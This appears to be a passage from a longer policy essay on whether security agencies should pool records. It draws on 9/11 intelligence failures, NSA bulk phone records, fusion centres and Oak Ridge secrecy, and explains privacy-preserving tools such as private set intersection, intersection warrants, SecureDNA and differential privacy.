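The warning on the NSA reports was a real restriction, although permission could have lifted it. The obstacle in August was mostly a misunderstanding. By then Jane and another FBI analyst had learned that Mihdhar was probably in the country, and Jane asked the New York office to find him. One of the *Cole* investigators wanted to help, but Jane told him that "the wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations kept him out. When she consulted the FBI's national security lawyers and repeated that only intelligence agents could take part, he replied angrily that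 "someday someone will die".

The Commission concluded that everyone involved was confused about the rules. The NSA had already approved sharing its information with the investigator, who could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* case. The agents with the most relevant experience stayed out of the search because their colleagues thought the law was stricter than it was.

The search went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Jane had marked the request "Routine", which gave him 30 days, and on 11 September he was still sending out inquiries. The Commission thinks that a better-staffed search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, but that investigators would have needed luck even if they had started on 23 August. If the FBI had found the men, it could have held them on immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case,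 which might have disrupted the plot.

Other failures in the same chapter happened among people who already had access to the information. Several members of the CIA's Bin Ladin unit opened the cable about Hazmi's flight, but none acted on it. In April 2001 the agency began analysing reports about an unidentified man called Mukhtar, who seemed to be planning terrorist attacks. On 28 August the Bin Ladin unit received a cable identifying Mukhtar as a nickname of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who turned out to be the plot's organiser, but nobody connected it with the earlier reports.

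In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that Bin Ladin might be sending students to American flight schools. The managers he addressed did not see his memo until after the September 11 attacks. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, told the 9/11 Commission he wished 500 analysts had been looking at information about Bin Ladin instead of two.

The 9/11 Commission also compares the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs without an attending physician to make them work as a team. This comparison seems right, and it describes poor management as much as poor access to information.

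The Commission also had the advantage of hindsight. Between 20 January and 10 September 2001, the president's daily intelligence briefings contained more than 40 articles related to Bin Ladin. In one of them, for the 6 August briefing, CIA analysts wrote that the FBI had about 70 related investigations under way. After an attack, investigators look for missed links but rarely count the ones that looked just as promising and led nowhere. Without that count, it is hard to estimate how often wider sharing would have helped.

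### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Keeping information separate can also create danger. During the Second World War, a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium for the atomic bomb, which scientists were designing at Los Alamos, New Mexico. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that senior staff at Oak Ridge knew what they were separating but not how the bomb worked, and that the workers under them did not even know what they were making. The Army wanted to keep this information from them.

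Oak Ridge kept getting a measurement wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting. He saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution through the plant and learned they intended to handle the purified material the same way. The Army had worked out how much uranium a bomb needs and knew the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons down, which makes them far more effective at splitting uranium, so a much smaller amount in solution could start a deadly reaction.

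Feynman inspected the whole plant and found the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room, but had missed another lot on the other side of the same wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman answered that the staff could not follow the rules without understanding them, and the colonel thought about it for five minutes and let him explain. The staff then set up groups to make their own calculations, and engineers designed the next plant with the danger in mind.

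Other accounts confirm the secrecy. Speakers at a panel summarised by Oak Ridge National Laboratory said that most of the project's thousands of workers had no idea what their work was for. William Wilcox, a chemist at the wartime plant who later became the city's official historian, could refer to uranium only by a code name, under threat of imprisonment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)*. W. K. MacCready, who helped run a wartime separations plant, recalls in another of the museum's interviews that he could not tell his operators which chemicals they were using. These accounts make Feynman's story plausible, but they do not confirm the details about the boxes, which he may have embellished for the sake of a good story.

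He tells a similar story about Los Alamos. Young technicians there ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to explain the project to them, they solved nine in three months. The explanation was probably not the only cause of the speedup, since the group had also changed managers and learned to run several problems at once.

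In both stories, people lacked general knowledge, which Feynman could share without showing them anyone's personal records. A monitoring office can do the same by teaching its staff why a certain kind of order is dangerous. But training has limits, since tests have shown that DNA suppliers who see only their own orders can miss what they would see if they pooled them.

### What the NSA's telephone records achieved

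The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal watchdog with access to classified files, examined 12 cases in which intelligence agencies said records from the NSA's bulk telephone programme had contributed to a success. The board sorted the cases by how the records had helped, and some fit more than one category.

| How the records helped | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
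| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Gave quick leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who was sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab and had no part in planning an attack. He was not entirely unknown, because the FBI had investigated him years earlier and his telephone number had already come up in other open investigations.

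Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, which the NSA discovered by reading emails to an al-Qaeda courier it was already watching. The telephone records later supplied a number for one plotter, whom the FBI already knew about. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

The weak results matter more because the agencies had chosen these 12 cases to defend the programme. Elisebeth Collins Cook, one of the two dissenting board members, disagreed with the board's analysis of how well the programme worked, Rappler reported.

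Some officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has been no fire. This argument deserves to be taken seriously for catastrophes, because a system that stops one plot every ten years on average has about a 50% chance of stopping none in seven years. A poor record over seven years therefore proves little by itself. But plots did occur while the programme was running, and the board pointed out that it gave no warning of the subway plot, the attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the attempted car bombing in Times Square.

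Officials also argued that the programme could have exposed Mihdhar, who had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA had listened to the calls but did not know where he was calling from. The board answered that the case was "a failure to connect the dots, not a failure to collect enough dots". The NSA knew the safe house's number, it said, so the government could have asked American telephone companies for records of calls to and from that number alone.

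The programme merged telephone call records from several companies but did not join them to other streams, such as laboratory orders or chip registries. The board's report is therefore strong evidence against collecting everyone's call records, but only indirect evidence against combining different streams.

### Fusion centres

Fusion centres are closer to what pooling would involve. They are state-run offices where police and other agencies share information with one another and with the federal government. The Department of Homeland Security began supporting them after the 2001 attacks. By 2012, government estimates of the federal cost ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*.

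That year a Senate subcommittee published the results of a two-year inquiry. Its staff had read more than 600 unclassified reports from the centres, covering about a year, and could not identify one that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. The department had cancelled nearly a third of the reports before publication, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken its rules on civil liberties. One report concerned a Muslim community group's list of recommended books.

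Homeland Security called the inquiry outdated and inaccurate, and complained that it focused on the reports and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. The subcommittee's own parent committee also denounced the findings and credited the centres with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases" (Dansky, 2012). Both objections could be partly right, because a phone call between two officers who met at a fusion centre would not appear in a written report. But the book list suggests that some staff had plenty of information and poor judgement about what mattered.

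### Predicting rare events

In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), the engineer Jeff Jonas and the policy analyst Jim Harper argue against the hope of some advocates of pooling that software will find plotters by their pattern of behaviour. They contend that terrorist attacks are too few and too different from one another for software to learn what preparation for an attack looks like. Credit card companies, by contrast, can predict fraud because they have many thousands of examples to learn from, and a mistake usually requires only a telephone call to the customer.

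The Cato report concluded that data mining is "not well suited to the terrorist discovery problem", a conclusion Schneier (2006) recommended to readers in *CATO Report on Data Mining and Terrorism*. A committee of the US National Research Council reached a similar conclusion in 2008. Reason (2009) noted that the committee objected to scanning the general population for suspicious patterns, not to mining data about particular suspects.

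An NSA data miner quoted by Abbott Analytics (2010) admitted that "we'll probably be wrong 99 percent of the time" but thought this far better than guessing at random. In the invented model, the pooled rule is wrong about 98% of the time even when all the flags are independent, but it would still be very useful. Whether 98% is tolerable depends on what happens to the people on the list. A discreet check of public records would do most of them little harm, but a dawn raid would do much more.

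Taipale (2007) defended predictive tools before the Senate and proposed tamper-proof audit records, among other controls, to keep them under oversight. In written answers after the same hearing, Harper (2007) conceded that secrecy made it hard to tell which government programmes used data mining or whether it worked. The programmes may have had successes that nobody outside government heard about, although the oversight board saw classified files on the telephone programme and was not impressed by it.

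### The security cost of wide access

After 2001, American agencies tried to correct a failure of separation by sharing more information. The State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a classified military network that hundreds of thousands of people could use. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of the cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, along with hundreds of thousands of military reports. The wider sharing had helped make the leak possible, and the department responded by cutting the network's access to its cables.

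Edward Snowden, who exposed the NSA's telephone programme, was a contractor, so wide access can extend to people outside the agency. (The two leaks also informed the public about conduct that many people thought it had a right to know about. The oversight board concluded that the telephone programme lacked a legal basis. But an archive that a conscientious employee can copy is equally open to a spy or a blackmailer.)

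Suppose each reader has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking in a given year. With 50 readers, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.05% a year, but with 500,000 readers it is more than 99%.

Pooling makes leaks worse even if nobody new gains access to classified material. If three offices with 50 readers each let all 150 read everything, the chance of a leak stays the same, but each leak can now expose all three offices' data, perhaps with the records already linked. A thief who stole only the DNA archive would still have to work out which phone belonged to the biologist.

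Secrecy does not reliably stop insiders either. At Los Alamos, scientists discussed their work much more freely than at Oak Ridge, and one of them was the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs. The security services listened to telephone calls and read letters but caught no spies there, as Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, points out. (Feynman once borrowed Fuchs's car, which he later learned Fuchs had been using to carry secrets to Santa Fe.)

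### Access or attention?

The 9/11 cases differ in whether anyone could already open both of the relevant records. At the New York meeting, no FBI agent could. The agents had an active case and were asking the right questions, but two people in the room believed they weren't allowed to share the answers they had. With better access, the search for Mihdhar would probably have started in June instead of August. The Bin Ladin unit, by contrast, received the cable about the nickname and could have found the CIA's earlier reports on Mukhtar. Sharing those documents with more agencies would have given more people a chance to notice the connection, but it would also have given everyone more to read.

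Access seems to matter most when an investigator already has a name and a reason to ask about it. After 9/11, Jonas and Harper recommended a sharper focus and the ability to bring together information about specific suspects. In a paper quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Finding Suspects Isn't the Problem* (2006), they note that the hijackers had shared homes, post office boxes, credit card numbers and contact telephone numbers. An investigator who began with Mihdhar and Hazmi could have used ordinary record linkage to look for the others, without scanning the whole population.

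The evidence for pooling is weaker when investigators have no name to start from and the system has to find suspects in everyone's records. Neither the telephone programme nor the fusion centres showed much success at this. A catastrophe-monitoring system may face the same problem, since a lone plotter might have no known associates and no previous record. The potential death toll could justify tolerating many more false alarms than ordinary counterterrorism does, but it doesn't make the system any better at distinguishing plotters from scientists.

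This evidence also doesn't fully settle the question for DNA and chip records. These records may be more informative than telephone calls because few people have any reason to acquire certain materials. If so, combining flags from those streams could work better than the NSA's call records did. Using the model, the offices could test this before anyone pools the streams. Each office could count how many flags it raises among ordinary customers and check whether the other offices flag the same kinds of customer.

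### When AI does the reading

AI should help most with failures of attention. A language model could have compared each new name in every cable that reached the Bin Ladin unit with all the earlier ones. It would probably have flagged that the Mukhtar in the August cable might be the Mukhtar in the spring reports. It might also have alerted Jane that the NSA had approved sharing its information, if someone had recorded the approval where the model could access it.

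None of this would have required the CIA to share its files with another agency. AI therefore weakens one of the arguments for pooling, because an office that can use it to read all its own records relies less on outsiders to notice what it missed. AI would not have helped the FBI agents in New York, because they needed records that belonged to someone else.

AI also makes it practical to check more alarms. Again using invented numbers, if a model reviewed every flag from the three separate offices, cleared 99% of the innocent people and kept 90% of the plotters, about 8.4 plotters and 3,000 false alarms would remain. That is more plotters than the pooled rule finds, and the list is short enough for human investigators. But the model needs new evidence to tell plotters from innocent people. Rereading only the record that caused the flag is unlikely to be enough, and opening the person's other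 records would pool them.

A model that compares every pair of flagged people, which human analysts never had time to do, will also find more coincidences. The 300,000 people with flags form about 45 billion pairs. If chance alone makes one pair in a million look like conspirators, the model would report about 45,000 false conspiracies, perhaps with a fluent explanation for each.

The risk of leaks could rise or fall. If a model reads the archive and passes on only a few alerts, far fewer people need access, which reduces the risk of another leak like Manning's. But the model's account can open everything, so a stolen credential or a dishonest administrator could expose the whole pool.

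Someone must also decide whether to believe a warning. In August 2001 the FBI's Minneapolis office was investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, who had little knowledge of flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The agents suspected he might be planning a hijacking, but they could not persuade headquarters that they had grounds for a warrant to search his laptop. When a Minneapolis supervisor said he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, a headquarters agent replied that this was not going to happen. A model could have produced the same warning sooner, but headquarters could still have dismissed it.

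## How to raise a joint alert without pooling the records

To apply the two-flag rule in the invented model, the offices only need to know which people have flags in more than one stream. They don't have to see what any record contains or learn who has only one flag. Private set intersection, a cryptographic tool, fits this job closely because it lets parties learn which entries their lists share and nothing else about the lists.

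### Masking each entry twice

One version, which OpenMined's *Private set intersection with Diffie-Hellman* explains, borrows its arithmetic from Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. It works because the order of two exponents doesn't matter:

(*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ

After each step of this arithmetic, the offices divide by a large prime number *p* and keep only the remainder. Raising a number to a power is then easy, but if *p* has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work back from the result to the exponent.

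Suppose the chip office and the DNA office each have a list of flagged addresses.

1. Both offices turn each address into a number *h* with the same public hash function, which converts any text into a number that looks random.
2. The chip office chooses a secret exponent *a*, raises each of its numbers to that power and sends the results to the DNA office. The DNA office does the same with its own secret exponent *b*.
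3. Each office raises the numbers it has received to its own secret power and sends them back.
4. The offices compare the two lists of doubly masked numbers. An address on both lists produces the same number on each.

Here is a toy run with *p* = 47, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5:

| Entry | Hash | After one mask | After both masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip office: the biologist's address | 4 | 17 | **34** |
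| Chip office: another address | 9 | 24 | 25 |
| DNA office: the biologist's address | 4 | 37 | **34** |
| DNA office: another address | 6 | 21 | 2 |

The biologist's address matches. With a prime as large as those used in practice, neither office could tell which addresses produced the other's unmatched numbers. If one office returns the other's doubly masked numbers in their original order, the other can see which of its own addresses matched, but shuffling them first reveals only how many matched.

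Exchanging the hashes without exponents wouldn't protect entries that an outsider can guess, though it would be simpler. One modern graphics card can hash all 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers in seconds, and the exchanged hashes can then be matched to the numbers. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness for short pieces of DNA. Mixing a secret key into the hash stops outsiders from testing guesses, but both offices need the key, so each could still test guesses against the other's list. With separate exponents, the chip office can't test a guess against the DNA office's list unless the DNA office applies *b* to that guess.

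An office can, however, put guesses on its own list. If it entered every address in the country, it would get the other office's whole list back as matches. Fienberg (2006), in *Privacy and Confidentiality in an e-Commerce World*, points out that a well-known protocol of this type assumes "semihonest" parties, who follow the rules but study every message for extra information. In that protocol, one party also gets the answer first, and the other must trust it to pass the answer on. A monitoring system would at least need a cap on the length of each list and some proof that every entry comes from a real flag.

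### Three offices and untidy addresses

If a third office joins, it adds a third exponent, and every number comes out as *h*ᵃᵇᶜ after passing through all three offices in any order. When the offices compare the finished lists, they see the addresses that appear on two lists as well as those on all three. That works for the two-flag rule, but it reveals too much if the law allows an alert only when all three agree. More complex protocols can keep an entry hidden until a chosen number of parties hold it.

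Inexact matches are a worse problem. A hash function gives "12 Mill Lane" and "12 Mill Ln" unrelated numbers, so the masked versions don't match. Fienberg complains that the literature typically assumes error-free data, although real records usually contain errors. The offices can convert addresses to a standard form before hashing them, or enter several spellings of each, but every extra entry adds another chance of a false match.

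Secure computation, the family of methods that includes private set intersection, could in principle run the Fellegi–Sunter calculation on encrypted fields. It would be much slower, and a clerk could no longer check the doubtful pairs, because checking them requires reading the records.

Monitoring offices can answer some questions without revealing names. *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2022) presents a large-scale protocol for several parties that outputs a sum, with Section 702 surveillance as the application. Offices could use such a count to check how often their flags overlap among ordinary customers.

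### Intersection warrants

In 2010, security cameras recorded little that could identify two bank robbers nicknamed the "high country bandits". The FBI therefore asked phone companies to list every phone that had connected to a tower near any of three robbed banks around the time of that bank's robbery. It received more than 150,000 numbers, according to the ACLU's *Cell Tower Dumps*. One phone had been near all three banks around when they were robbed, and its owner was one of the robbers.

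The search worked, but the FBI also got the numbers of nearly 150,000 bystanders. No established procedure governed what it did with them afterwards. Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a protocol that would have found the same phone without exposing the others. It divides the work among several agencies, three in their test:

1. The agencies take the lists from a repository in which every phone number carries a layer of encryption for each agency. The encryption is random, so the same number looks different each time and nobody can spot a match by eye.
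2. The first agency removes its own layer from every entry and adds a mask with a temporary secret exponent, as in the address example. The second and third agencies then do the same.
3. All the random layers are now gone. Identical phone numbers have identical masked values, and the agencies look for values that appear on every list.
4. The agencies remove the masks from those entries alone, then delete their temporary keys.

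Any agency can stop the process before the last step. If a search meant to find one robber matches 400 phones instead, one agency can delete its key, and the others can't read any of the results. The agencies would then have to agree on a narrower warrant and start again.

The original program took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 entries. In *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016) cut this to 10.5 minutes by processing many entries at once on better computers. Either time is short compared with a criminal investigation, so slow processing is no longer a good reason to collect everyone's numbers in readable form.

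The 2016 paper extends the method to searches that follow calls outward from a suspect. The phone companies return an encrypted list of everyone within a set number of hops. The warrant also sets a maximum number of contacts, so that the search doesn't spread through hubs such as restaurants. In a test that used a Slovakian social network in place of phone records, a search returned 27,338 encrypted entries in under two minutes. The agencies can then intersect that encrypted list with others and read only the overlap. In a monitoring system, one list might contain a known plotter's contacts and the other the customers who placed flagged DNA orders.

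Under Segal and colleagues' openness principle, any process that handles private information about people who are not under suspicion must be unclassified, so that citizens can read and challenge it. The details of a particular case can stay secret. The privacy guarantee holds only if at least one agency refuses to join the others in decrypting everything, and no phone company passes data to an agency outside the procedure. The researchers suggest three agencies to match the three branches of government, which is probably better than three offices under one minister.

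### Screening DNA orders without seeing them

Baum and colleagues built SecureDNA, which compares orders for synthetic DNA with a list of hazards without revealing the orders to whoever holds the list, or the list to whoever holds the orders. Customers want to protect their trade secrets, and a readable list of dangerous sequences could help someone do harm.

The supplier's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and hashes each to a number *h*. It blinds *h* by raising it to a random power *r* and sends *h*ʳ to a set of keyservers, which apply a secret key *k* and return *h*ʳᵏ. The software then cancels *r* to get *h*ᵏ. This keeps the sequence from the keyservers and the key from the supplier. The supplier sends *h*ᵏ to a database that stores the hazards in the same form, and the database returns a decision on the order.

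| Party | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| Supplier | The order, which it already had, and whether any piece matches a hazard |
| Keyserver operators | Nothing about the order or the hazards |
| Database operator | The order's length, which stored entries it matches, and possibly that two customers' orders share a piece |

If a single keyserver held the key *k*, anyone who stole it could hash every possible piece and decode both sides. SecureDNA therefore divides the key among several servers. With five servers, any three can do the calculation together, but two servers' shares reveal nothing about the key. The servers also replace their shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three of them between replacements. They limit how many pieces they process, which prevents the supplier from decoding the hazard list by trying every possible piece.

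The system tests for exact matches, as in the address example, and stores predicted variants of some hazards so that it can catch those too. Baum and colleagues tried it on more than 67 million letters of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made for real customers. It would have refused 0.41% of the genes, all of which were closely related to a listed hazard. The supplier also gets a signed, dated receipt showing that it screened the order against a particular version of the database, so an auditor can check compliance without reading the order.

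SecureDNA judges orders as they arrive, but detecting a split order requires information from several suppliers. S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would require screening protocols to include "privacy-preserving submission of information" about orders for potential sequences of concern. This information would go to a common mechanism that would look for split orders across suppliers. The Secretary of Commerce or an independent organisation that the secretary designates could run the mechanism.

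The provision usefully covers only orders that may involve a listed sequence, so the biologist's Huntington's fragments would presumably never reach the mechanism. But the bill doesn't define "privacy-preserving". Masked entries that only several keyholders together can open would qualify, and arguably so would an ordinary database with the names removed. The bill also doesn't specify how long the mechanism may keep submissions or which agencies may search them. It exempts customers' information from freedom-of-information requests, where applicable, which protects it from the public and competitors but doesn't stop other government offices from seeing it. The Commerce Department would have to settle these details in its regulations.

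The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the bill merged with the House version and enacted early in the next Congress. It also notes that under the existing executive policy, screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A screener that deliberately avoids seeing the order would presumably need the supplier to provide the customer's name.

### From a match to a name

Suppose the weekly comparison finds one address flagged by both the chip office and the DNA office. The flags belong to different people, neither of whom is plotting anything. A biologist moved her server without updating the registry, and a colleague in the same building ordered something on the list of concern.

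The offices now have a match and a case number but no name. An independent authority, perhaps a court, receives the case number and the type and seriousness of each flag. Before it reveals anyone's identity, it can ask a narrower question, such as whether the same customer caused both flags. Here the answer is no, and the authority might reasonably close the case without anyone learning whose server moved.

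This step-by-step approach is called selective revelation. Its best-known advocates were working on Total Information Awareness (TIA), a programme that the US Defense Department's research agency began in 2002 to search government and private databases for signs of terrorism. An analyst would send a query to a security barrier, and software behind it would search the real records. The analyst would get back a general description with nothing private in it, and would need further authority to see more detail. Sweeney, who had found the governor's hospital records, described a "sliding scale of identifiability", in which the data would become more identifiable as the evidence grew stronger.

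Teresa Lunt's team at the research centre PARC planned to build the barrier as a separate device, a "privacy appliance", that someone outside the government would operate. It would block queries that could identify ordinary citizens, give identifying data only to authorised users, and keep an unalterable record of what everyone did. Congress stopped TIA's funding in 2003, and the research on the appliance ended with it. Three years later, Fienberg knew of no public prototype. He also observed that no disclosure-control method limits what happens once "authorized users" obtain exactly linked files.

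Giving the authority one of the keys in the intersection warrant can help enforce its role, because the offices then can't unmask a name without its participation. In the TIA design, by contrast, the barrier held readable records that its operator could have looked at.

Each decision should then go into a log that nobody can quietly edit. A common method is a hash chain, in which every entry includes a hash of the one before it:

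*L*ₙ = *H*(*L*ₙ₋₁, *decision*ₙ)

Changing an old decision would change every later value of *L*. If the authority publishes the newest value each week, anyone who kept a copy can detect the change.

Cryptographers have proposed similar methods for auditing secret warrants in public. When a judge seals an order, she publishes a commitment, which is a hash of the order together with a long random number. Without the random number, people could guess likely orders and hash them, as with phone numbers. The public can see that an order exists and when she issued it, but can't read it. When the sealing period ends, the judge releases the order and the number, and anyone can confirm that the text hasn't changed. Some proposals add statistics on how often agencies use the procedure, and eventual notice to the people concerned. Delayed notice would help the biologist, because no monitoring office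 could warn her in advance.

A log only proves that nobody altered the decisions recorded in it. To prevent unlogged searches, the keyholders' software has to refuse any request that lacks a published commitment.

As a last step, the offices can destroy the temporary keys and the masked lists after each comparison, so that nothing from the comparison is left to search later. The original records remain, and DNA suppliers must keep theirs for at least eight years. Baum and colleagues also suggest keeping masked copies of old orders, with the keys divided among trusted parties who would release them after a catastrophe. Investigators could then check past orders against a newly discovered hazard, which could help to trace an attacker. Under this scheme, any deletion rule would have to specify which copies it covers, and somebody would have to define in advance what counts as a catastrophe.

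### When the match is the secret

All of these protocols hide the entries that don't match, but that may not help the biologist. Suppose one office enters customers who bought fragments of the Huntington's gene, and another enters people who have called a neurology clinic. Even if private set intersection works correctly and reveals only the overlap, it returns her name, and her presence on both lists exposes her family's illness.

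Fienberg traces this to the security proofs, which establish only that the owners of the databases are protected from one another. Two companies could compare customers without giving away their lists, for example, but the method wouldn't protect the customers from what the comparison shows. Someone therefore has to approve the choice of lists as well as the method of comparing them.

Repeated comparisons also leak information. If an office compares a list of 1,000 people on Monday, then removes the biologist and compares again on Tuesday, a drop in the number of matches shows that she was one of them. With enough well-chosen lists, an office could rebuild the pool one entry at a time, defeating the purpose of the protocol. Query limits slow this down, but setting them requires a way to measure how much each answer reveals.

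Fienberg warns that "safe releases" from separate databases don't guarantee privacy once someone merges them. Suppose the DNA office says only that a sensitive order came from one of five laboratories, and the chip office says only that a server belongs to one of five laboratories on its own list. If only one laboratory is on both lists, anyone who knows that the order and the server belong to the same customer can identify that laboratory. Lunt's team seems to have recognised this problem, since one of their diagrams put a privacy appliance in front of each database and an additional one in front of the combined data.

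### How the losses add up

Differential privacy gives the measure that query limits need. It covers answers to which a computer has added random noise. Take two versions of a database, *D* and *D*′, that differ only in one person's record. A method *M* is differentially private at level *ε* (epsilon) if, for every set of possible answers *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*]

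The person's record can then make any answer at most exp(*ε*) times as likely, or about 2.7 times at *ε* = 1. If an observer thinks the odds are 1 to 1,000 that the biologist has a flagged order, one published answer can raise them to at most about 1 to 370, whatever else the observer knows.

Privacy losses from separate answers add up. If three monitoring systems each publish one statistic a week at *ε* = 1, the combined loss for a person who is in all three can reach *ε* = 3. The observer's odds could then rise twentyfold in a round, to about 1 to 50. After 52 weekly rounds the total can reach 156. The guarantee still holds, but it no longer rules anything out, because it allows the odds to rise by a factor of exp(156), a number with 68 digits. Finer accounting lowers the total only to about 144, and requires accepting a one-in-a-million chance that the bound fails.

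The offices could instead fix the total for the year at *ε* = 1 and divide it among the 156 answers. With the usual type of noise, a count would then typically be off by about 220, compared with 1 or 2 before. An office could still publish how many DNA orders the country flagged, but the noise would hide the number of flags in one building.

An alert about a person can't meet a strict version of this standard. The two-flag rule found a plotter with probability 0.648. At *ε* = 1, changing one person's records can reduce that probability by a factor of at most 2.7, so the system would also raise an alert about an innocent person at least 24% of the time, or 24 million false alarms in a country of 100 million. Reducing the rate to the model's three in a million would require an *ε* of at least 12.3 for a single round. Differential privacy is therefore suited to the statistics that help offices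 decide whether to compare their streams. Alerts need the other protections, which are few comparisons, approved lists and an authority that can say no.

### Does a private search invite more searching?

Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *You Still See Me*, accept that the cryptography works but object to what it lets organisations do. Data protection laws mostly apply to data that identifies someone, and the duties they impose weaken or end when the data no longer does. An organisation that adopts a privacy-preserving method can therefore combine records that legal, commercial or security concerns had kept apart, and describe the result as compliant.

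Their main example is a 2018 deal in which Mastercard sold Google data on customers' purchases so that Google could find out whether its advertisements led to sales in shops. Google said that its encryption stopped each company from viewing the other's identifiable information. That may well have been true, but Google could now track the effects of online advertising in physical shops, which the customers had not asked for. Yew and colleagues cite a study of public attitudes in which one participant objected that "if there's privacy, then you're not using my data".

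Yew and colleagues still approve of some uses of the tools, such as a study of wage gaps in Boston in which employers contributed pay data for a calculation that everyone knew in advance. They propose building purpose limitation into the software by restricting how many times it may use a piece of data, for how long, and for which kinds of calculation. SecureDNA's keyservers already limit the number of uses.

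Advocates of structured transparency respond to this criticism by calling for systems that permit one agreed use of information and prevent the rest. Besides hiding the inputs, such a system must reveal no more in its output than people agreed to, let outsiders check the data and the calculation, and have rules about who can change it. Google's assurance covered one of these requirements. The advocates also argue that refusing such tools often leaves people with cruder surveillance. Segal and colleagues make the same point about the police, who they say will keep searching phone records whether or not cryptographers help them.

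That reply is convincing for the bank robberies, where the FBI had already collected 150,000 numbers in readable form and the protocol would have replaced something worse. It is weaker for catastrophe monitoring, because chip, DNA and call records are still mostly separate, and a masked comparison of all three would be a new search of people whom nobody suspects. The search could also be easy to extend. Once the software works for three streams, adding bank records as a fourth takes another exponent and another list, and the operator can still truthfully say that nobody sees the entries that don't match. A legislature could guard against this by approving each pair of lists separately, as though the offices were going to compare them in readable form.
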